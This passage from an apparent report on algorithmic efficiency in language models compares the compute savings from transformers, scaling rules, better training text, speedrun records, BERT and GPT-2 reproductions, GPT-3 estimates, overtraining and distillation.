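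By the fitted formulas, the modern transformer reaches a loss of about 5.4 with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and an LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute to match it. With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the transformer reaches 4.7, and the LSTM needs about 15 times as much. This ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. If both fitted trends continue to 10²² FLOP, the LSTM would need about 3,000 times as much compute as the transformer.

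The lines for the two transformers are nearly parallel, so the team treats the changes between them as worth about the same at every scale. This is only approximately true. A slope difference as small as that between 0.089 and 0.093 would double the gain over seven orders of magnitude.

Earlier research is mixed on whether architecture affects the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs, and a 2022 study of translation that found little difference between transformers and models that mixed the two designs.

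The team extended its curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a leading training run in 2023. The total gain there is about 3,360-fold, made up as follows:

- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer;
- 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and training text;
- 2.6 times from changes that the team treats as equally useful at every scale.

This total is equivalent to a gain of 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, and most of it comes from one invention. It is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. The team suggests that better text, untested innovations or errors in the slopes could explain the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that the team attributes to ten years of better hardware.

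### The balance between model size and text

The 3.7-fold gain comes from the scaling rule behind Chinchilla, the model that beat the much larger Gopher by training on more text. Under the older rule of Kaplan and colleagues, most of any increase in training compute, C, went to a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27. The Chinchilla rule increases the two at more nearly equal rates.

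Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference by putting both rules into the Chinchilla formula for loss. At around 10¹⁹ FLOP the rules give almost the same result. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older rule calls for about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, which is less than one token per parameter. The best split under the formula is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. (This is well above the usual 20 tokens per parameter, because the best ratio depends on how one fits the formula.)

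The predicted loss is 2.22 under the older rule and 2.12 under the newer one, and a developer using the newer rule could reach 2.22 with 3.7 times less training compute. The advantage keeps growing with the compute budget, reaching about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP by the same calculation.

Rebalancing also reduces the compute needed to run the model. At the same training budget, the 6-billion-parameter model would predict better than the 50-billion-parameter one and need only about an eighth of the compute to process a page. But the gain comes from correcting a mistake, so developers who already use a good balance cannot get it again.

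### Why the rate depends on the starting point

Byrnes gives an example of how a fixed design can seem to improve as computing budgets grow. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 computing budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets, and nobody changes the transformer in between. Someone who measures progress against the LSTM will still find a tenfold software gain.

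Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing amounts of computing. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly improvement over ordinary transformers is zero.

Byrnes concludes that the 22,000-fold estimate is mostly an artefact of the method behind it. A commenter replied that the estimate draws on many models of different dates and sizes, so it should show no progress if later models do no better with the same compute. The commenter conceded that the results are very noisy because date and compute rise so closely together in the data.

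Whether software has already cut the computing needed a thousandfold depends on the starting point. The extrapolated figures imply a cut that large for someone who would otherwise train an LSTM to the level of a leading 2023 model. For someone who starts with a well-balanced 2017 transformer, the other changes in the study reduce the computing needed by a factor of only about 2.6.

Gains that grow with scale may also be harder to discover without a lot of compute. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that they become easier to notice as compute budgets grow. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly have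 missed. Past software progress may therefore have depended on growing compute budgets, which both revealed better methods and increased the gains from them.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest transformers in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, judging by their size and the amount of text. The estimate for 2023 therefore requires extrapolating nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, describes this as a serious weakness, because a slope measured on small models may change at larger scales.

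To test how much the slopes matter, Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes 25% smaller or larger while holding fixed the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Changing the slopes without holding any measured loss fixed gave a range from 17 to 2.16 million, but this also changes the losses within the range the team measured. Even in the narrower range, the total could be below or above a thousandfold.

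A direct test would be very expensive. If the 3,360-fold figure is right, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a leading transformer of 2023, slightly more than Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

The LSTM might also do better with more tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on how to scale LSTMs. The team found that two-layer LSTMs performed worse than one-layer LSTMs. But it also points out that researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent was inherently worse than newer optimisers for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Finding better settings for LSTMs could similarly shrink the 352-fold gain.

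Other simplifications could make the total too low. The team counts mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the estimates differ considerably. The models also processed only 128 tokens at a time, about a hundred words, so the experiments may miss much of attention's advantage on longer texts.

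### Old and new recipes crossed with old and new text

Changing the text makes an experiment harder to interpret, because the loss depends on the text as well as the model. Patel and Han therefore compared models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published way of building and training a model and one public collection of text. The methods begin with GPT-2's and end with that of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The first text collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The last, UltraFineWeb, draws on much larger scrapes of the web, which its creators filtered with a program trained to predict what text improves a model.

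The experiment worked as follows:

1. They trained combinations of recipes and text with five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. All the models used the same tokeniser.
2. For each combination and budget, they tried different model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens.
3. They tested the models and plotted the score against compute. Because scores on such tests are noisy, they repeated the runs behind these curves at least three times from different random starting points.
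4. They took the score of an older combination and found the smallest amount of compute with which a newer one reached it. The ratio of the two amounts is the gain.

The results for 10¹⁹ FLOP were:

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Yearly gain | Error range for the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.0 times | 1.51 times | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times | 1.19 to 1.29 |
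| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Better text saved more than three times as much compute as better model recipes. If the two gains multiplied, the total saving would be about 44-fold. Six years at the measured joint rate gives only about 15-fold, with an error range of about 11 to 20, so uncertainty in the joint rate alone does not explain the difference.

Patel and Han report that the gains from better recipes and better text are mostly independent. In a grid of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, adding one number for the recipe and one for the text accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. This is consistent with the joint saving in compute being smaller than the product of the separate savings, because gains that add in points need not multiply in compute. Better text lets a model reach the old score with a twelfth of the compute. If scores rise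 steeply with the first units of compute and more slowly later, each further cut from that smaller budget loses more points, so the points added by the better recipe offset a smaller cut than they would have at the full budget.

This explanation probably accounts for only part of the gap. The better recipe adds a factor of 3.7 on its own, but only 1.25 once a developer has the better text. For the curve to explain all of that difference, scores would have to rise about six times as steeply at the smaller budgets. The recipe may also help less at smaller budgets, as the transformer does in comparison with the LSTM. Or the benefits of the better text and the better recipe may partly overlap, for instance because both help a model with the same easy questions. Such overlaps and noise together account for 12% of the variation in the grid, and Patel and Han ran each combination only once.

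Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the model. In both experiments, multiplying the separate gains overstated the total by a factor of nearly three. Multiplying a list of published improvements can therefore produce an estimate of a thousandfold saving that no actual model would achieve.

At 1.57 times a year, a thousandfold cut would take about 15 years. Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is lower than the threefold yearly gain from published models. Their largest computing budget was about 70,000 times smaller than that for the earlier 8-billion-parameter example. Many changes to models were meant to stabilize very large training runs or handle longer texts, and small models gain little from them. Patel and Han also left out text written by other models, new material from human experts and all post-training.

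The gain from better text may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that poor text wastes much of a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb it along with the good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model must train on the same pages many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. A study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that most older collections of web text are within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, although one newer collection's creators claim a tenfold gain. The evidence at larger scales is therefore consistent with a useful gain from better text but does not confirm the 12-fold figure.

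The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES mainly tests knowledge of English prose from the web, and they expect coding tests to give very different results. A model trained on the Pile may well read contracts better than one trained on OpenWebText, but an average OLMES score would not show it.

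### How much of the progress is in the text

Before this experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, and that analysts should count the two separately. His main example is Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says its architecture and training setup are practically the same as those of Llama 2, yet it performs far better. He believes a developer using only text like Llama 2's would need several orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3.

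He also points to what AI developers spend on training material. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply material written and labelled by people, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, and he thinks most of it came from AI developers. Developers would be unlikely to pay so much if the material did not improve their models.

Millidge presents this as a view from experience, without detailed measurements. He proposed testing it by training an older and a newer design on both older and newer text with the same compute. Patel and Han's experiment is close to this, and its result supports his view for small models. The 12-fold gain is only slightly more than one order of magnitude, so it doesn't support the claim that better text gives gains of several orders of magnitude. Qwen3's developers also used large amounts of text written by other models, and Patel and Han did not test text of that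 kind.

Part of his argument gives a reason to doubt that these gains are gains in understanding. Developers choose and write training text that resembles the tests, so he compares a newer model to a child whose parents have drilled them for an exam. He expects Llama 2 to know more than a newer model about obscure forum posts from 2008, for example, because nobody tests for them and newer training collections leave them out.

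Epoch AI regards text produced by larger models as the strongest part of Millidge's case. Its example is DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction, not counting the compute for BERT. Epoch AI also notes that the best models kept improving over the previous year although training compute grew little. Better text can explain this more easily than gains that depend on larger compute budgets can.

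Some of the disagreement is about what to call an algorithmic gain. A commenter on Byrnes's analysis argued that text written by a model should count as one, because better algorithms produced it. Developers also use algorithms to filter web pages, so the saving comes from software in both cases. The distinction still matters for how long the gains can continue, because there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed stock of web pages, and Patel and Han did not test whether text written by models can extend that stock.

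### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies to it

Byrnes tried to divide all the progress in language models since 2018 by kind. He says that he is not an expert and has never trained a language model, and he revised his estimates after readers objected. The revised version looks like this:

| Kind of change | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Core design and training method, apart from the transformer itself and its correct balance of size and text | Probably under 10 times since 2018, or about 30% a year |
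| Methods that make long texts practical | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Fitting programs to particular chips and model sizes | Perhaps 3 to 20 times over an earlier version, with a ceiling |
| Better text, including text from larger models | Important, but no overall figure |
| Training on human preferences, long reasoning, handling of images and similar additions | Important, but not easily expressed as efficiency |

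The figure of under 10 times is the product of about 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 for the small changes Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2 for changes they did not study. Like the other products, it could be too high if the gains do not fully multiply.

One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of the field's more than forty innovations. Several of the others appear in DeepSeek-V3 and in Kimi K2, another large Chinese model. According to this reader, a newer optimiser called Muon alone cuts the computing needed by a factor of about 2. A co-author replied that the team knew of these methods and considered them important, but had set out to explain an estimate that covered the period up to mid-2023. Byrnes raised his figure from 3–5 to 10. Another reader objected that small experiments could easily miss methods that work only at large scale, which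 would make even 10 too low.

The third row of the table covers programs that keep chips busy. Such programs can speed up training without reducing the number of operations, but the gains are limited because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. The large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that the first reader listed used 30% to 55% of their chips' rated speed, with no strong upward trend. Engineers worked hard over those years, mostly to keep efficiency from falling as clusters of chips grew.

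Byrnes thinks that some estimates count this work twice. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that software was improving efficiency about fourfold a year. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' speed, buys more chips, sees communication delays cut this to 40%, and then improves its programs until it is back at 60%. An engineer could fairly report a 1.5-fold software gain, but an analyst who has already counted all the new chips at 60% would count that gain twice by including it. Byrnes does not know whether Amodei's figure includes such cases. Some readers also pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may not apply to earlier years.

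The first reader also noted that Gopher, from 2021, matches two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on the HellaSwag test with roughly a tenth of the compute. In HellaSwag, a model must choose a sensible continuation of a short passage, which is closer to ordinary reading than a chemistry exam is. Gopher's developers used the older, worse balance of model size and training text, and the reader found no method in their paper that would explain the advantage.

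Byrnes replied that Gopher's developers had far more news and about twenty times as much text from books (2.1 terabytes against roughly 100 gigabytes). He acknowledged that better tuning or unpublished methods could explain the result equally well. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train the same model on both collections, but Gopher's text is not public.

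## Old models rebuilt with current methods: GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT

Nobody outside Google DeepMind can retrain Gopher on its original text, but anyone can try to match an old model's scores with less computing. A researcher picks a model with known scores, trains a new one with current methods until it does as well, and compares how much computing each took. Because the target is fixed, the researcher doesn't need to fit a curve through models of different sizes and dates. The saving is also measured on a real model, not estimated by multiplying gains that other people measured separately. The least certain figure is usually the old model's computing, because developers rarely published everything needed to work it out.

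### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) puts the cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a small public program for training language models. In January 2026, nanochat trained a model in 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The model scored 0.2585 on CORE, which combines the results of 22 tests, slightly above GPT-2's 0.2565.

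The training cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, according to a statement by Karpathy that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not say how much each contributed. The total can be roughly divided using the chips' rated speeds, their rental prices and the 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives for the run.

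| | 2019 | January 2026 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for training | about 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21 |
| Operations a rented chip could do per dollar at full speed | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3 |
| Share of full speed achieved | 11% | 50% | 4.5 |

This report counts only the 21-fold fall in operations as software progress. Most of that fall came from training on less text. GPT-2 probably processed about 100 billion tokens, while the new model processed 8.8 billion. The new model also does a little over half as much arithmetic per token, so the compute needed to read a page fell by less than a factor of two.

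The 2019 operation count is the least certain number in the table. OpenAI did not say how many passes GPT-2 made through its training text, which was about 10 billion tokens long. The table's figure is based on ten passes, while Epoch AI considers 12 most likely, with an average guess near 20. If the operation count is off by up to a factor of three either way, the saving in operations is between 7-fold and 62-fold, or between 1.3 and 1.8 times a year. The share of full speed would change to compensate, since the length of the 2019 run is fixed.

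The hardware row is uncertain too. Nvidia also advertises an H100 speed twice as high, but it applies only when many of the numbers are zero, which is not the case in ordinary training. Using that speed would raise the estimated gain from hardware to nearly 13-fold and lower the gain from better chip use to about 2-fold, but would not change the estimate for operations.

Some of the 21-fold saving came from correcting a wasteful training method. GPT-2's developers trained it on a small collection of text many times over. A developer in 2019 who had known to gather more text and train on it once might have saved a good deal of computing without any new invention.

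### Later records, and the noise in them

By early March, nanochat could match GPT-2 in about two hours, for $48. These are the successive records on eight H100 chips:

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | Most multiplications use 8-bit numbers |
| 5 February | 2.76 | The model processes twice as much text before each adjustment |
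| 3 March | 2.02 | A different collection of training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 | Changes that an AI agent found by running its own experiments |

At $24 an hour, the last of these runs cost about $43, a thousandth of what it cost to reach GPT-2's level in 2019, but by the estimate above, software cut the number of operations by a factor of only a few tens.

The CORE score used to judge these records varies between training runs. Karpathy trained the 3 March version seven times, and scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three runs scored below GPT-2, although the average was just above it. He trained the 9 March version five times, and the average was comfortably higher, at 0.269. He could probably have stopped training a little sooner, but he also wanted to match the previous record's loss.

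GPT-2 is also a low target. It writes fluent sentences but loses track of facts and of who did what. nanochat's documentation compares talking to a model of this level to talking to "a kindergartener". These runs are good evidence of how much computing weak language ability takes, but only indirect evidence of how much it takes to read a contract.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a more detailed record for a smaller model. Contestants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a fixed collection of web pages, in the least time on eight H100 chips (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 27. Contestants may change the model and the training method but not the text, and they must run their program enough times to show that it did not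 reach the target by luck.

The target comes from Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. His training run took 45 minutes, and the record has since fallen as follows.

| Date | Time | Main change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better-tuned training, rotary position encoding |
| 11 October 2024 | 22.3 minutes | The Muon optimiser |
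| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | A new activation function, extra normalisation inside attention and better starting values |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 minutes | Mainly shortcuts that carry information from early layers to later ones |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Mainly a faster attention program that handles longer stretches of text |
| January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | Many smaller changes |
| February 2026 | 95.2 seconds | Many smaller changes |

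Muon is the best-known product of the competition. Training repeatedly adjusts large grids of parameters, and the raw adjustment to a grid is often strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon evens out these strengths before applying the adjustment, so the model also learns from the weak directions. Doing this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Jordan reports that a model trained this way needs about a third less text, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

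Nearly all of the early speedup came from needing less text. By early 2025, training took 15 times less time and 14 times fewer tokens (0.73 billion instead of 10 billion). Estimates of the operations in each record run suggest that better chip use made training only about 1.1 times faster over the whole competition. The original program already used its chips well, so there was little to gain.

Progress has slowed greatly. The record training time fell 15-fold in the first eight months, then less than 2-fold in the following year. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it stayed near three minutes until July 2025, when a new round of changes began to bring it down to 2 minutes 20 seconds. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) describes how an AI system later cut it from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, a gain of 1.6%, mostly by reorganising how the program moves data in memory. The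 two earlier AI contributions were smaller.

### Where the figure of 1.6 times a year comes from

The lowest yearly rate in common use, about 1.6 times, comes from this competition. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds, a 28-fold gain. Spread over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, that is 1.61 times a year. But the contestants made all of the gain in 20 months, after May 2024, which works out to about 7 times a year.

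The two rates measure different things. Seven years is the better period for judging how fast useful ideas accumulate, because the 45-minute program used a 2019 design and the latest one uses a 2026 design. Several of the improvements, such as rotary position encoding, had also been published well before anyone entered them in the competition. The sevenfold annual rate mostly reflects how quickly a group of enthusiasts can improve a program that already ran efficiently on its chips but used a five-year-old design. It would be a poor forecast, since the gain over the most recent year was only about 1.9-fold.

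The 1.6 figure also leaves out some savings. The 45-minute run already trained on 2024 web text, in a single pass, and needed about a tenth of the tokens that the original small GPT-2 probably used. Counting that gives a total saving of about 300-fold, or 2.2 times a year. But this total multiplies a measured gain by a guess about OpenAI's training, and it applies to a very small model. For the large GPT-2, the direct comparison gave a 21-fold saving, or 62-fold at the top of its range. Better text and better use of it seem to have saved less there, perhaps 3- or 4-fold instead of 10-fold.

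### Do the tricks work on larger models?

Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's methods are unlikely to help at much larger scale. His example is a cap on how strongly the model can favour one token over another, which imposes extra structure on the network. In the one larger test he reports, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with the methods of October 2024, reached GPT-2's score on HellaSwag for $233. Karpathy's 2024 reproduction had cost $576. That is a 2.5-fold saving, compared with about 3.5-fold for the same methods on a model one-twelfth the size. The two comparisons use different targets, so the saving may not really have shrunk, but most of it clearly carried over to the larger model.

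Karpathy took most of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun, but some of the speedrun's changes did not work in nanochat, and he warns that settings tuned on small models do not carry over to larger ones. He had tuned the amount of text per adjustment on a 12-layer model, and later found that a 26-layer model worked better with twice as much. But the AI agent behind the 9 March record experimented only on a 12-layer model, and its changes carried over easily to one with 24 layers.

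Muon has had the most success in larger models. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) cites two later papers that found benefits from it in much larger models, and Bicker notes that Moonshot AI used it to train Kimi K2. A 1.5-fold saving that holds at every scale is useful, but a thousandfold cut would take about 17 independent savings of that size.

### BERT and the GLUE tests

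The GLUE tests come closer to measuring language understanding than loss on web pages does. GLUE has nine English tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another. Google's BERT, released in 2018, scored much higher on GLUE than earlier models, and researchers have since tried to match its scores with less computing.

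BERT's developers picked out 15% of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals, so it got no direct feedback on the other 85%. In 2020 Kevin Clark and colleagues at Stanford and Google changed this training task in a model called ELECTRA. A small helper model replaces some tokens with plausible alternatives, and the main model has to classify every token as original or replaced. If the helper turns "the chef cooked the meal" into "the chef ate the meal", the main model has to label "ate" as replaced, and it also learns something from classifying the four unchanged words.

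Clark and colleagues trained a small BERT and a small ELECTRA with the same compute, 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. BERT scored 75.1 on GLUE and ELECTRA scored 79.9. ELECTRA had already reached 76.0 after an eighth of its training, so its new training task cut the compute needed to match BERT about 8-fold. The small ELECTRA also beat OpenAI's original GPT of 2018, which had used nearly 30 times as much compute. That comparison is less informative because GPT processes text only from left to right, so it cannot use the words that come after the one it is predicting. The large version of ELECTRA matched RoBERTa, a more heavily trained BERT, with less than a quarter of its compute.

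The small ELECTRA has about 14 million parameters. A thousandfold cut from the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples would leave 8 million, so on these tasks a model from 2020 is already close to that size. But ELECTRA does far less than a general language model. It needs further training for each task, and then only assigns a label or score to a sentence or pair of sentences.

Later projects tried to match BERT itself. In 2022 Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein gave themselves one day on a single graphics card to train a language model, an exercise they called cramming. Their model scored slightly below the standard BERT on GLUE. Their fastest card could do at most about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, a fifth of what Clark and colleagues estimate for training BERT. Changing the type of transformer made little difference to how much the model learned from a given amount of computing.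 Most of the changes that helped let the card process more text in the day.

In 2023 MosaicML trained a model called MosaicBERT to a GLUE score of 79.6 in 1.13 hours on eight A100 chips, for about $20. Google had reported the same score for the standard BERT, though on a different set of questions. At full speed, the chips could have done about 10¹⁹ operations in that time, so MosaicBERT needed at least 6 times less computing than BERT. If the chips ran at 40% of full speed, as is common, the reduction was about 16-fold. Over five years, the computing needed fell by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.7 a year, much the same as for GPT-2.

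The most recent models in this line use more compute for training than BERT did. The smaller version of ModernBERT, from 2024, has 149 million parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 30 times as much as BERT. Its successor NeoBERT, from 2025, has 250 million parameters and was trained on slightly more text. Their developers wanted better models that were still small enough to run with little compute. In one comparison on GLUE, ModernBERT scored 88.4 and BERT scored 84.7.

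Scores like that 84.7 are only safe to compare with others from the same paper. The standard BERT scored 79.6 in Google's own paper and 82.2 in the ELECTRA paper, because researchers use different questions and tune the model differently for each task. These gaps between papers are as large as many of the claimed improvements.

GLUE is also a weak test of the hardest part of understanding. One of its nine tasks consists of Winograd schemas, in which a pronoun's meaning depends on knowledge of the world. The BERT paper left this task out of its average because of problems with how the task was built. Clark and colleagues left it out of these comparisons because models trained in the usual way could hardly beat a program that always gives the more common answer. The savings of 6- to 16-fold were therefore measured on the other tasks.

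### GPT-3, on paper

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, about 350 times the figure assumed for GPT-2. According to an informal calculation from early 2024, OpenAI could by then have trained an equally capable model with 170 times less compute and 414 times less chip time. The training would take less than an hour on 1,264 H100 chips. These figures are estimates, with no trained model to confirm them.

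The calculation multiplies six factors, each with a wide range around it.

| Change | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Small improvements to the transformer and its training | 2.5 |
| Mixture-of-experts design | 2.5 |
| Unpublished improvements at OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.0 |
| Better text | 2.2 |
| Better use of the chips, including lower-precision numbers | 2.5 |

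The central figures for the first five multiply to 144, and the estimate of 170 comes from repeatedly drawing values from the ranges instead. The calculation excludes text written by GPT-4 or any other model at or above GPT-3's level, because a developer building the best model has no better one to learn from. This exclusion makes the calculation a fairer test than the comparisons in which a small model learns from a larger one.

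Some of the factors are easy to check. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters but trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with a third of the compute, which matches the factor of 3 in the table. This smaller model would also need about 12 times less compute to read a page. The factor of 2.5 for chip use is plausible too. GPT-3 trained on 10,000 V100 chips for 14.8 days and used only about 20% of their rated speed, so reaching 50% would account for the whole factor.

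The evidence for the other factors is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.33 or 2.7 for a similar list of small improvements, depending on the method, so the 2.5 used here is near the high end. The 3.5 for unpublished improvements is the largest factor and has the least evidence. It is inferred from signs such as competitors' difficulty in matching GPT-4, which could have other causes. Without it, the saving in compute falls from 170-fold to about 50-fold.

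Multiplying the gains together is also doubtful. The calculation estimates each gain as if the earlier ones were already in place, to allow for overlap. But in both controlled experiments that tested multiplication, the product of the separate gains was nearly three times the gain from the combined changes. Correcting for a similar discrepancy here and leaving out the unpublished improvements would reduce the estimate from 170-fold to about 16-fold. Over the four years from 2020 to 2024, that is a gain of 2 times a year instead of 3.6.

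## Experiments in making trained models cheaper to run

Someone who already has a trained model and wants it to read a billion pages cares about inference compute, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP a page for the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. Matching GPT-3 with less training compute doesn't help them. Developers can make a trained model more efficient to run in several ways, but some of these save memory or time without changing the number of operations.

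Memory matters because a chip must fetch a model's parameters before it can multiply by them. A model writes one token at a time and normally needs all its parameters for each. At full speed, an Nvidia H100 can do the arithmetic for one token in about 16 microseconds, but fetching the model's 16 gigabytes of parameters takes about 4.8 milliseconds, 300 times as long. When the model reads a 1,000-token page, the chip can use each parameter it fetches for all the tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching.

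### Smaller models trained on more text

The simplest way to cut inference compute is to train a smaller model for longer, which researchers call overtraining. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues note in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that running a language model over its lifetime typically takes much more compute than training it, so the extra training can reduce total compute.

The Chinchilla formula for loss gives a rough idea of the cost. Start from a model with the best balance of size and text, shrink it, and calculate how much more text it needs to reach the same loss:

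| Reduction in model size | Increase in text | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 12 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 times | about 800 times | about 100 times |
| more than about 10 times | no amount is enough | |

Halving the compute needed to run a model takes very little extra training compute, but the extra amount rises steeply with further reductions. There is a limit because a small model has some loss that no amount of text removes. The exact limit is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the scaling formula in 2024, and their constants put the limit at a reduction of about 7 times. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson considered several techniques in 2023 and estimated that cutting inference compute by one order of magnitude requires about one to two orders of magnitude more training compute.

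The smallest Llama 3 is well inside the limit. By the original formula, a balanced model with the same loss would have about 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens. Meta instead used 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which doubled the training compute but cut the compute for reading a page by a factor of 3.3. The savings make up for the extra training compute once the model has read about 10 trillion tokens, or 10 billion pages.

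### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that its "teacher" gives to every possible next token, not just to predict the token that came next. If a sentence breaks off after "the beginning of a beautiful", the teacher may give high probabilities to both "day" and "life", and the student learns from a single example that both are sensible.

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) reported an early experiment in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. They started with every second layer of BERT and trained this smaller model on BERT's outputs. DistilBERT had 66 million parameters, 40% fewer than BERT's 110 million. The 97% quoted earlier is its GLUE score of 77.0 divided by BERT's 79.5. Halving the layers roughly halves the arithmetic, and the time for one test on an ordinary processor fell from 668 seconds to 410.

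The loss varied by task, which the average does not show. On RTE, where a model must infer whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 69.3 to 59.9. On judging whether a film review is positive, which a reader can often do from a few words, it fell only from 92.7 to 91.3.

DistilBERT probably saved much less training compute than Epoch AI's figure of 3% of BERT's compute implies. Sanh and colleagues give no figure for BERT but compare DistilBERT with RoBERTa, which used 1,024 chips for a day. DistilBERT used eight similar chips for about 90 hours, or 2.9% of RoBERTa's chip time. By the ELECTRA paper's estimate, 3% of the standard BERT's compute would be about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At full speed, DistilBERT's eight chips could do that in under five of their 90 hours, even with 32-bit numbers.

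Neither percentage includes the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues count three costs: training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 8 billion parameters learns from 160 billion tokens, and a student with 1 billion parameters then learns from 100 billion. By the usual rules of thumb, the costs are:

- 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train the student;
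- 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to run the teacher on the student's text;
- 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train the teacher.

Counting the teacher, the total computing is about 16 times what the student's training takes alone. If the same teacher is used to train a hundred students, each student's share of the teacher's training is small, though somebody still has to run the teacher. A developer who doesn't already have a teacher must supply the full amount of computing.

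To find out when distillation is worth the extra computing, Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, then worse ones, apparently because the student could no longer imitate the teacher well. With enough text or compute, ordinary training always matched distillation. When they counted the teacher's training as part of the compute used for a single student, ordinary training gave the lower loss for every amount of compute they considered.

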